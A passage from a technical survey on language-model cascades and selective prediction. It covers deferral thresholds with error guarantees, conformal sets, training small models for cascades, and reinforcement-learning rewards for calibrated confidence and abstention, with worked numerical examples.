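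The two entropy results are hard to reconcile. A model that gives "D" a probability above 0.999 should almost never produce four different letters in five samples. Perhaps the sampled answers included other text before the letter, or the entropy calculation used different probabilities from the sampling. The near-zero values may therefore reflect how Mudgal measured token entropy more than how small models behave in general.

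*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where deferring more made the system less accurate. It uses decision models, which choose a verdict from a fixed list and give a probability for each option, to judge whether 9,852 texts contain certain kinds of error. The cascade starts with the strongest of three decision models and passes its least confident verdicts to a weaker one, which can pass some on to the third. The paper measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on texts with the error and accuracy on texts without it.

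For contradicted facts, invented facts and conflicts with a source document, balanced accuracy peaked when the first model deferred 20% to 30% of the texts and fell when it deferred more. At the peak, the cascades beat their strongest member by 1.9 to 3.3 points. They also matched or beat the generative model GPT-6 Sol at 1% to 3% of its cost. For logical contradictions, the best cascade deferred nothing. These results fit the theory that a weaker expert can help where the first model is close to guessing, but that past some level of confidence the first model is more likely to be right than the expert.

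The optimal threshold can also vary within one task. *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence* (Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that fills in product details for an online shop or abstains when the information is missing. A fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model was tested on about 408,000 examples, with average log-probability as the confidence score. The score's AUROC was 0.86 for numbers but only 0.72 for free text. Wrong abstentions were harder to filter out, because 47% of them had scores in the same top range as 75% of the right ones. The best policy kept all the small model's abstentions and set a separate confidence threshold for each type of value, with no need for a learned router.

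### Thresholds with an error guarantee

An operator may want a promise that no more than, say, 10% of the answers the system keeps will be wrong. A threshold that meets this target on past queries may have done so by luck. Shen's procedure allows for that:

1. Collect the model's answers and confidence scores on 200 labelled calibration questions.
2. For each possible threshold, count the answers it would keep and the errors among them.
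3. Calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper limit, which is the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with those counts.
4. Choose the lowest threshold with an upper limit within the target. If there is none, defer every query.

The upper limit on the error rate has to allow for the number of thresholds tried, since one of many may look good by chance. Suppose a threshold keeps 100 answers, of which five are wrong. If the operator chose this threshold in advance, the 95% upper limit is 10.2%. If the operator picked it from ten candidates, each candidate is allowed a tenth of the 5% chance of failure, and the limit rises to 13.5%. Neither limit meets a 10% target, even though the observed error rate is 5%.

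If the procedure returns a threshold, there is at least a 95% chance that the true error rate among kept answers is within the target. This assumes that the calibration questions and future queries are independent draws from the same population, so the guarantee no longer holds if users start asking about different topics.

The price is coverage. Shen tried the procedure on 22 combinations of model and test, and only three met a 20% target:

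| Model and test | Queries kept | Actual error rate among kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No combination met a 10% target. Gemma3-12B did not qualify even at 20% on ARC-Challenge, although it answered 89.2% of the test questions correctly. More calibration questions would tighten the limits, but the confidence scores were also weak, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66. Recalibrating the scores without changing the order of the answers would not help separate right answers from wrong ones, because the possible thresholds would still select the same sets of answers.

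Shen also tested thresholds chosen on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the 20% target, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

### Conformal sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a score. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) uses the size of this set to decide whether to defer. It draws 16 answers from the small model and scores each option as 1 minus its share of the samples, so common answers have low scores. If options A to D appear 10, 4, 1 and 1 times, their scores are 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94.

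The operator chooses a miss rate α, the share of queries on which the set may leave out the correct answer. To calibrate the system, the operator sorts the scores of the correct answers on n labelled questions from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. With 99 questions and α = 0.1, it is the 90th score. For a new query, the set contains every option with a score at or below the cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 0.5 leaves only A, so the system returns A. If the cut-off is 0.8, the set contains A and B, so the system defers. A smaller α raises the cut-off, which makes the sets larger and sends more queries to the large model.

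The set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, even if the model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. This guarantee assumes that the new query is exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.

This guarantee is an average over all queries, including those the system defers, so the error rate among the small model's accepted answers can exceed α. Suppose α is 0.1 and the small model's set has one option on 30% of queries. All the permitted misses could fall within that 30%, making a third of the accepted answers wrong. For a cascade of two models, Dou and colleagues prove that the system accepts a wrong answer on at most a fraction 2α of all queries. If the second model's set also has several options, the system returns that model's most common answer without a guarantee.

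The experiments covered four families of models on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks. The conformal method had higher accuracy than the best simple rule in 49 of 72 comparisons, tied in 6 and lost in 17. However, the comparisons used each method's most accurate settings on the test data and did not require equal costs, so they don't show that conformal sets give higher accuracy at the same cost.

The sets can also be too large to be useful. At α = 0.1, the small Llama model's sets contained a single answer for 95.6% of questions on an easy reading test but for none on MMLU-Pro, where the typical set contained all ten options. This happens if the correct answer is missing from the samples on more than a tenth of the calibration questions. The cut-off then reaches 1 and every option qualifies, so the guarantee holds only because the set excludes nothing.

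On MMLU, the small model settled on one answer for 31.3% of questions. Dou and colleagues count the small model's work as 1 unit per query and the large model's as 2.7, so the cascade used an average of 2.86 units. The cascade got 75.1% of questions right, while the large model alone got 74.8% right and used 2.7 units.

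## Does training the small model for its place in a cascade help?

A deferral rule can only work with the answers and confidence scores that the small model produces. Retraining that model can help the pair in two ways: the small model may be right more often, or its scores may become a better guide to which queries to defer. If the small model alone is right on a share $a_S$ of queries, the large model on a share $a_L$, and the system defers a share d, the pair's accuracy is

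$$a(d) = (1-d)\,a_S + d\,a_L + g(d),$$

where g(d) is the gain over deferring the same share at random. Retraining the small model leaves $a_L$ alone, so the pair's accuracy changes by $(1-d)\,\Delta a_S + \Delta g(d)$, where Δ marks a change. At 30% deferral, a small model that becomes two points more accurate adds 1.4 points to the pair even if g stays the same. Any good fine-tuning might do that, so a method designed for cascades has to show more.

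### Skipping the tokens that both models get wrong

In 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed cascade-aware training, which they believed was the first method to train a language model for its place in a cascade. The large model is already fine-tuned and stays fixed. For each training example, both models read the query and the correct answer up to a given token and predict that token. If the correct token is the top choice of at least one model, it counts towards the small model's loss. If both models prefer something else, the loss skips it. The loss is

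$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \Big( w \log p_S(y_i) + (1-w) \sum_{v} p_L(v)\, \log p_S(v) \Big),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for one that the loss skips. $p_S$ and $p_L$ are the two models' probabilities for the token at position i, and v runs over the whole vocabulary. With w = 1 this is ordinary cross-entropy with some tokens removed. A smaller w adds distillation, which trains the small model to match the large model's probabilities for all tokens as well as to produce the correct one.

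Suppose the question is when Canberra was founded, and the reference answer, "March 12, 1913", has four tokens. The probabilities are invented, and w is 1.

| Correct token | Small model's probability for it | Whose top choice it is | Ordinary loss | Cascade-aware loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.25 | Large model only | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 12 | 0.02 | Neither | 3.91 | 0 |
| , | 0.60 | Small model only | 0.51 | 0.51 |
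| 1913 | 0.90 | Both | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The day of the month makes up about two thirds of the ordinary loss. It also has the strongest effect on training, because gradient descent raises a correct token's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability. That difference is 0.98 for "12" and only 0.10 for "1913". Cascade-aware training doesn't use any of the small model's capacity on a detail that even the large model can't predict.

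The filter doesn't quite match Wang and colleagues' argument for leaving hard queries to the large model. Only the large model gets the token "March" right, which is a reason to defer, but the loss still trains the small model on it. The filter drops only tokens that neither model can predict, which may include errors in the training data. In one of their experiments, a filter that kept every token the large model gets right, regardless of the small model's prediction, did nearly as well as the full method, which fits this reading. A filter based only on the small model made training very slow. Wang and colleagues discuss both specialisation and the removal of noisy labels as explanations, and leave open how much each contributes.

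### The PaLM 2 experiments

Wang and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 Gecko as the small model and PaLM 2 Otter as the large one. They used three collections of tasks: SuperGLUE, which tests language understanding with fixed answers; WMT22, for translation between English and Chinese, Japanese and Russian; and FLAN2021, for which they report 39 tasks scored by accuracy and eight by BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference. They mixed the tasks within each collection and set a single threshold on the average log-probability.

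The paper reports the saving on SuperGLUE inconsistently. The main text gives 13% less computation at 87% accuracy, while a figure caption gives 50% less at 86%. The caption also mentions 13% fewer deferrals, so the two may describe a similar gap in different units. For example, a deferral rate that falls from 26% to 13% drops by 13 percentage points, or by half. Both report a 2-point gain in accuracy at a fixed budget, but they name different budgets. There is clearly a saving, but its size is uncertain.

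On the generation tasks, cascade-aware training raised Gecko's BLEU scores even without deferral. The cascades improved too, but less than on classification. The method made Gecko alone better on some individual tasks and worse on others. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the filter removing more tokens from difficult tasks. On seven of the 39 FLAN2021 tasks, no training method stood out.

Wang and colleagues split the cascade's accuracy on individual SuperGLUE tasks into the part from answers Gecko kept and the part from answers by Otter. Otter's part was about the same whether Gecko had ordinary or cascade-aware training, so the improvement came from the answers Gecko kept. On MultiRC, a reading test, cascade-aware Gecko was more accurate even with no deferral, which is a gain in $a_S$. On ReCoRD, another reading test, the two versions were equally accurate with no deferral and differed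 only once the system began to defer, which is a gain in g. So the method can produce both kinds of improvement, and the mix depends on the task.

### Lowering confidence where the small model is wrong

Rabanser and colleagues aim directly at g. They start from a small model that can already do the task and fine-tune it with a loss called Gatekeeper,

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{right}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{wrong}}.$$

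$L_{\text{right}}$ is the usual cross-entropy, summed over the tokens that the small model currently predicts correctly. On every other token, $L_{\text{wrong}}$ penalises the distance between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution, in which all V tokens of the vocabulary are equally likely:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, U) = \sum_{v} p_v \log (p_v V) = \log V - H(p),$$

where H is the entropy, here with natural logarithms. If there were only four possible tokens and the model gave 0.7 to a wrong one and 0.1 to each of the others, the penalty would be 0.45. At 0.25 each it would be zero. Reducing the penalty means raising the entropy, and for language models Gatekeeper's deferral rule is a threshold on average token entropy, so training moves the very score that decides whether to defer.

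In the Canberra example, Gatekeeper would flatten the small model's predictions for both "March" and "12", because the model gets both wrong, and nothing in the loss would train it to produce either. Cascade-aware training would still try to teach the model "March". Gatekeeper therefore comes closer to leaving hard material to the large model. Lowering the weight α takes it further in that direction, by putting more emphasis on removing the small model's confidence where it is wrong and less on reinforcing what it has right.

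Rabanser and colleagues report that, with Gemma language models, Gatekeeper improved deferral over an untuned model by a factor of 7 on ARC-Easy and 10 on ARC-Challenge. They measure deferral with the ratio $s_d$, which is 0 for random deferral and 1 for their ideal rule. These factors may overstate the improvement because they depend on how close the untuned model's score was to zero. For example, a rise from 0.05 to 0.5 is tenfold but still only halfway to the ideal. Asking the model to express low confidence, or to reply "N" when unsure, did not reliably help, and the model often stayed confident in wrong answers.

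The experiments with PaliGemma, which takes images and text as input, included questions with checkable answers and image captions. For captions, Gatekeeper raised the correlation between PaliGemma's confidence and Gemini's quality scores. That is encouraging for open-ended text, but Gemini's scores can be wrong, and the training signal is cruder than the evaluation because Gatekeeper compares tokens one by one. If the reference has "bicycle" and the model predicts "bike", training makes the model less confident in a good caption. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation.

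### What better deferral does to the small model

On both the language and the image tasks, lowering α improved deferral but made the small model less accurate on its own. In the formula for the pair's accuracy, $\Delta a_S$ is negative, and whether $\Delta g$ offsets it depends on how often the system defers.

As an invented example, suppose the large model is right on 90% of queries. Tuning the small model with a low α cuts its accuracy from 70% to 62%, but raises the deferral rule's share of the possible gain over random deferral from 0.3 to 0.7. Rabanser and colleagues' ideal curve defines the possible gain, and for simplicity we assume the share is the same at every deferral rate.

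| Share deferred | Effect of the less accurate small model (points) | Effect of better deferral (points) | Change in the pair's accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −7.2 | +1.8 | −5.4 |
| 30% | −5.6 | +5.4 | −0.2 |
| 50% | −4.0 | +6.8 | +2.8 |
| 70% | −2.4 | +4.1 | +1.7 |

More than doubling the deferral score barely makes up for the small model's lost accuracy at 30% deferral, and doesn't make up for it at 10%. A phone that can usually reach a server might use a low α, while one that is often offline needs a small model that is good on its own. An operator therefore has to know the deferral rate before choosing α, but can change a plain threshold at any time without retraining.

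Because the trade-off leaves the tuned model less accurate, an improvement in deferral can't be a side effect of a generally better model. The image experiments support this, since Gatekeeper also raised AUROC there, a separate measure that doesn't depend on the large model.

### Reusing the large model's earlier answers

A cascade normally discards everything the large model writes once the user has the answer. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Deferral to Learning*, keep it. Their system, Inter-Cascade, changes the small model's prompt instead of its parameters:

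1. When a query arrives, the system finds the two most similar queries that the large model has already solved.
2. It adds those queries, their answers and the large model's general advice on solving such problems to the small model's prompt.
3. The small model answers, and the system defers if its confidence is below a threshold.
4. After a deferral, the large model answers and writes new advice, which the system stores if the large model is confident enough.

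The store starts empty and reached about 20 megabytes after 20,000 queries, so storage is not an obstacle. The small model was GPT-3.5-turbo and the large one was Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old. Wu and colleagues compared Inter-Cascade with a plain cascade that had the same models and threshold but no stored advice. Each cell gives the result for the plain cascade, then for Inter-Cascade.

| Benchmark | Calls to Gemini | Pair's accuracy | GPT-3.5's own accuracy | Change in API cost |
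|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 59.4%, 30.8% | 66.0%, 70.4% | 15.0%, 48.1% | −49.6% |
| GSM-Plus | 46.3%, 32.4% | 52.8%, 58.3% | 22.5%, 38.7% | −30.4% |
| MetaMath | 49.3%, 23.7% | 65.2%, 71.6% | 35.0%, 58.2% | −52.2% |
| NASA-History | 26.7%, 22.5% | 71.9%, 72.6% | 66.2%, 66.7% | −15.8% |

The accuracies for GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus exclude queries that the system discarded because neither model was confident. The top three benchmarks are maths problems, many of them variations on one another, so advice on an earlier problem often fits a later one. NASA-History has no such variants, and the benefit there is small. The relevance of the advice matters. With randomly chosen advice on MetaMath, calls to Gemini fell only to 46.0% and the pair's accuracy reached 67.9%. On NASA-History, giving GPT-3.5 similar questions and answers without the advice lowered its own accuracy to 28.2%.

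Wu and colleagues' figures give little support for their claim that the advice also improves the small model's confidence scores. Gemini alone gets 79.7% on MetaMath, so random deferral at the two systems' rates would have given about 57% without the advice and 63% with it. Deferring by the confidence threshold scored about 8 points higher than random deferral in both cases. The advice made GPT-3.5 more confident in both its right and its wrong answers. The share of its wrong answers that passed the threshold rose from 34% to 53% on MetaMath, and from 53% to 57% on NASA-History. Their proof of better calibration assumes that the number of wrong answers passing the threshold falls, but it stayed at about 22% of all queries on MetaMath and rose from 18% to 19% on NASA-History. The savings come almost entirely from a better small model. On NASA-History, where the small model hardly improved,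 an operator could probably have saved a similar number of calls by lowering the threshold.

### Training several parts together

The methods above change one model and leave the deferral rule as a threshold. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, train the rule and all the classifiers in a cascade at once. Let $\delta_t$ be the probability of deferring at stage t. The probability that the cascade stops there is

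$$s_t = (1-\delta_t) \prod_{j<t} \delta_j.$$

The loss adds each stage's classification loss to the cost accumulated so far, multiplies the result by $s_t$, and sums over the stages. If the system defers a query with probability 0.9 at the start, the first classifier's mistake on that query counts a tenth as much as it would without deferral. Training therefore specialises each classifier in the queries it will have to answer.

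The classification part is a hinge loss, which reaches zero once every wrong label's score is low enough. Liu and colleagues prove that the excess deferral loss is at most $2^{T-1}(K-1)$ times the excess surrogate loss, for T stages and K labels. With three models and five labels the factor is 16, so a surrogate loss within 0.0001 of its minimum guarantees a deferral loss within 0.0016 of its own. For the same surrogate gap, the square-root bound for unrestricted functions described earlier guarantees only 0.02, though the two surrogates are on different scales. The proof for cascades assumes that a later model's output contains all the information about the correct label that the earlier outputs do, which is doubtful when a small model is right and a larger one is wrong.

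The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1, 70 and 405 billion parameters and a similar set of Qwen 2.5 models. Joint training adjusted only lightweight classifiers, which took as input a numerical representation of the question and of each model's answer, and left the language models unchanged. In tests on maths and commonsense questions, the method had a lower combined total of errors and costs than separately trained systems and earlier joint methods. The theory does not cover language models that change during training, and Liu and colleagues warn that full joint training may need a lot of computation.

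They also found that the router needs more labelled data than the classifiers do. To address this, they let the best classifier label a large set of unlabelled queries, use a smaller labelled set to correct for its errors, and change a routing decision only if the evidence clearly favours another model. On synthetic data with 2,000 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled examples, they report that this fixed 10.65% of routing errors and introduced 1.45% new mistakes. The procedure applies to routers, and extending it to cascades remains future work.

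Reinforcement learning doesn't need a differentiable loss, only a reward for the final result. *RLCascadeRouter* uses it to train only the routing policy. At about 59% performance, it cost 34% less in total than Avengers-Pro, a strong router, and at about 67% it cost 21% less. It also scored 2.17 points higher than GPT-5 alone at 31.6% lower cost. These savings required no change to any language model, so a retrained small model should have to beat this kind of system too.

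*RelayLLM* (2026) trains a small model to issue a command that hands part of the answer to the large model. The small model tries each question several times, with and without help. The reward depends on whether these attempts show that it can solve the question alone, that it can solve it only with help, or that neither model can solve it. *SATER* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains small models to give short responses and to decline when their confidence is low. It reports cutting computation by more than half and the delay of cascades by more than 80%. Part of this must come from the shorter responses, which would reduce both even if the deferral decisions were no better.

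*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) builds a cascade from models trained with different penalties for wrong answers, from 10 down to 0. The model with the highest penalty goes first, and each "I don't know" passes the question to a model with a lower penalty. On the MATH benchmark, the five-model cascade got 89.97% right with an average of 1.58 model calls, while a majority vote over 16 answers from the zero-penalty model got 91.05%. Without the zero-penalty model, the cascade got 88.54% right and 6.86% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. Adding that model raised the share of right answers by 1.43 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by 3.10. It is therefore worth adding only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

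### How fair are the baselines?

Cascade-aware training has had the most careful comparison. On SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues trained every version of Gecko on the same data, with the same learning rate, for 10,000 steps of 64 examples. Distillation is a stronger baseline than ordinary fine-tuning because, like cascade-aware training, it uses the large model's predictions on the training data. On classification, the filter with plain cross-entropy gave better cascades than distillation did, especially at low budgets, even though distillation had improved Gecko alone. On translation, the filter without distillation gave cascades about as good as distillation did. Combining the two usually helped. Cascade-aware training therefore has a smaller advantage over distillation than over ordinary fine-tuning.

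The comparison with learned deferral rules is weaker. Wang and colleagues adapted a router from image classification by feeding it the probability of every output token, padded with zeros to a length of 2,048. It did about as well as a plain threshold on classification and much worse on translation, but the adaptation may be the reason. Gupta and colleagues' trained rule uses quantiles, which summarise answers of any length, but the only method Wang and colleagues tested from that work was the lowest token probability. They also used one threshold for a mixture of tasks. A separate threshold for each type of output, which worked well in Mansoori and colleagues' product system, might have captured some of the same gain without a special training loss.

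Gatekeeper's main comparison is with an untuned model. This shows that the tuning changes deferral, but not whether ordinary fine-tuning or distillation on the same examples would have worked better for the pair of models. Rabanser and colleagues added two existing deferral methods as baselines in a June 2025 revision and conclude that Gatekeeper improves on standard confidence-based rules.

Inter-Cascade's baseline has a threshold with a statistical guarantee, but Wu and colleagues chose loose settings for it. On GSM-Symbolic, they allowed up to 60% errors among the small model's accepted answers and required only a 40% chance of meeting that limit. On MetaMath, the limit was 40% errors, and both cascades were well below Gemini's accuracy of 79.7%. Inter-Cascade was more accurate than the baseline and made fewer calls, so a different threshold would probably not reverse the result near that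 setting. However, the result is of little use to an operator who wants to stay within a point or two of Gemini's accuracy. Wu and colleagues also did not fine-tune the small model on the answers Gemini had already produced, which they suggest as a later addition.

A more decisive experiment would train copies of one small model on the same data, each with a different method: ordinary fine-tuning, distillation, cascade-aware training or Gatekeeper. Each copy would then be tested with a tuned threshold and, separately, with a learned deferral rule, using the same total compute. Replacing the large model afterwards, without retraining the small ones, would show how much of any gain remains after an upgrade.

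## Can a model be trained to rank its own answers and abstain?

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that is only 10% sure of its answer should still guess, because the guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this scoring helps explain why models still invent facts.

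"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that next-word prediction first teaches a model to invent facts, even if its training text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain when it doesn't know, but developers judge models mainly by accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 obscure factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

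### A penalty for wrong answers

The classic remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right expects p − L(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The break-even confidence is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. The earlier example of Chow's rule, with a threshold of 0.8, corresponds to a penalty of 4.

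Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that the model can use it to choose between guessing and abstaining. They tested four models on SimpleQA, with and without a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the question didn't mention scoring, the check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Under a penalty of 1, however, the check would have raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question stated that penalty, GPT-5 scored 0.18 without the check and 0.30 with it.

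But stating the penalty was not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by refusing every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* found that 11 mostly older models responded even less. On 1,273 medical questions, none ever abstained, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points. On one maths problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong answer. On harder science questions, however, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21%.

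### Three rewards for reinforcement learning

If instructions don't work well enough, a developer can change the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The usual method for questions with checkable answers is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its reward depends only on correctness:

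$$R_{\text{RLVR}} = c,$$

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As in the tests, abstaining earns nothing.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write a confidence s between 0 and 1 after its answer, in a marked field that software can read. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty, which is the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome:

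$$R_{\text{RLCR}} = c - (s - c)^2.$$

For an answer with probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty for miscalibration lacks this property. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, would earn 0, so the model would get a higher reward for giving the wrong answer.

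Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, reward the order of the answers instead. Their method, Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR), aims to reduce AURC, the average error rate over all coverage levels. It ranks n answers from least to most confident and gives the answer with rank r the weight

$$\alpha = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \frac{1}{n-j+1}.$$

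The reward is +α for a right answer and −α for a wrong one. Adding up the weights of the wrong answers and dividing by n gives exactly the AURC. Luo and colleagues also reward right answers because a penalty on errors alone would not train the model to be more confident in a right answer than in a lucky guess.

Here are the rewards for four answers with invented confidence scores:

| Stated confidence | Outcome | RLVR | RLCR | RLSR |
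|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Right | 1 | 0.99 | +2.08 |
| 0.8 | Wrong | 0 | −0.64 | −1.08 |
| 0.6 | Right | 1 | 0.84 | +0.58 |
| 0.3 | Wrong | 0 | −0.09 | −0.25 |

If the confidence scores were 0.54, 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51 instead, the RLCR rewards would change but the RLSR rewards would not.

AURC depends on the ranking of a whole dataset, while training sees only a few questions at a time. RLSR therefore ranks a pooled batch:

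1. The model writes 32 answers to each of 48 questions and states a confidence for each answer.
2. The program sorts all 1,536 answers by confidence and calculates their weights. Tied answers can share the average of their weights.
3. Each answer receives its weight as a reward or a penalty.
4. For each question, the program subtracts the average reward of the 32 answers. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

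Pooling lets the model learn to be more confident on some questions than on others. It also provides a training signal when all 32 answers to a question are right or all are wrong. RLVR gives such answers identical rewards, so the model learns nothing from them.

Under the reward for a single answer, however, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.2α on average, and one with a 95% chance earns 0.9α. Both earn more at a higher rank, so the reward encourages the model to state very high confidence in each. The total reward over the pool is highest when the 95% answer comes first, but the reward for the 60% answer doesn't include the loss from pushing other answers down the ranking.

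### Calibration and ranking are different goals

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotPotQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on facts from several paragraphs. They used Damani and colleagues' version, which removes one or both key paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had too little evidence. The results below are averages over this version and the original. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands.

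| Training | AURC | Calibration error | Accuracy on the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% |
| RLVR | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% |

RLCR is much better calibrated, but RLSR ranks the answers better. A model that is right on 45% of questions and always outputs a confidence of 0.45 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which answers to keep. If it instead output 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one, it would rank its answers perfectly but be very poorly calibrated.

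RLCR came fairly close to the first case. Its average confidence was 0.45 on questions that all three trained models got right and 0.39 on questions that all three got wrong. RLSR's averages were 0.89 and 0.52. An operator who only wants to keep the safest half of the answers needs this wider gap. Using RLSR's scores as probabilities would require recalibrating them on labelled data first.

RLSR's lead is less secure than it appears in the table. Over five random seeds, with some randomness in the answers, the average AURCs were 0.478 for RLSR, 0.509 for RLCR and 0.537 for RLVR. This reduces the gap between RLSR and RLCR from 0.07 to about 0.03. Most of the original gap came from the questions with missing evidence. On the unaltered questions, RLSR led by only 0.02, and RLCR was more accurate on its most confident 10% of answers.

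Luo and colleagues tested whether models trained on HotPotQA could meet a strict accuracy target on medical exam questions by abstaining on their lowest-ranked answers. They chose a threshold for 75% accuracy on 1,272 questions and applied it to 1,273 others. Without abstaining, all the models were right on 57% to 59% of questions. RLVR had no threshold that reached the target. RLCR answered 1.4% of the test questions with 72.2% accuracy, and RLSR answered 3.0% with 78.9% accuracy.

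RLSR met the 75% accuracy target, but it answered only 3.0% of the questions, or about 38, and got 30 right. A hospital using this system would still have to send the other 97% to someone else. Two more errors would have put RLSR below the target, and RLCR would have passed it with one more correct answer. An approximate 95% interval for RLSR's accuracy runs from 64% to 89%.

Simpler confidence scores also perform well. When Luo and colleagues used agreement among eight answers as the score, ordinary RLVR had an AURC of 0.37 on HotPotQA, better than the 0.44 that RLSR achieved with stated confidence. An RLSR model trained and tested with agreement scores reached 0.35. RLSR's main advantage is therefore that it gives a usable score after one answer instead of eight. Damani and colleagues found similarly that RLCR cut RLVR's calibration error on HotPotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, but its stated confidence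 had an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.72 for the average token probability of RLVR's answers. On other datasets, RLCR had the higher AUROC, 0.68 against 0.60, so training the model to state its confidence may help most when the questions differ from those it was trained on.

*RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by also using the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning. Like the other methods here, it doesn't account for whether an expert would do better on the questions the model rejects.

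### Training an explicit "I don't know"

A model can also learn to abstain without an operator setting a threshold. An older method, R-Tuning, does this with labelled examples. In the version that *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used as a baseline, the model answers each training question 256 times. If every answer is wrong, "I don't know" becomes the correct response in the training data.

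TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues compared it with a version that gives −1 for both abstaining and wrong answers. These are the average results for Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of factual questions, without access to documents:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
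| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Same reward for abstaining and wrong answers | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

R-Tuning over-abstains, meaning that it refuses questions the model could have answered. It made slightly fewer errors than TruthRL but gave only about half as many right answers. TruthRL also lost some right answers by abstaining, since the version that almost never abstained got another 10% of the questions right. On two of the four datasets, TruthRL still gave more wrong answers than right ones, so under its own scoring it would have done better by always abstaining.

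A high abstention rate can be reasonable when the penalty for wrong answers is large. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained each maths model in its cascade with a different penalty. Compared with no penalty, a penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.3% and right answers by only 0.9 points. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.8%, but it also reduced right answers from 88.5% to 62.9%. That is about three fewer right answers for each error avoided, so roughly 75% of the withheld answers would have been right. Answering breaks even at 91% confidence under this penalty, so by this rough comparison the refusals were reasonable.

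On logic puzzles, by contrast, the model trained with a penalty of 20 refused to answer any of them. At that penalty, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 95%. The model trained with a penalty of 10 was right on more than 99% of the puzzles it answered, and it would have scored 0.56 points per puzzle under a penalty of 20. Refusing everything scores zero, so training with the higher penalty failed to find a much better policy.

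*KARL* (2026) describes how this kind of collapse can happen. Early in training, the model gets many questions wrong, so the sampled answers to a question often include only errors and abstentions. Abstaining then earns the higher reward, so training makes it more common. Once all the sampled answers to a question are abstentions, they earn the same reward and the model stops learning from that question, even if it could have learned to answer it.

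There are several proposed remedies:

- **Adjusting the reward for abstaining.** *TIAR* (2026) bases this reward on how often the model's attempts succeed. It ranges from +1 if they all fail to −1 if they all succeed. Since the average reward for answering moves the other way, the break-even confidence remains 0.5, but a wrong choice between answering and abstaining becomes more costly.
- **Choosing a moderate reward.** *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.
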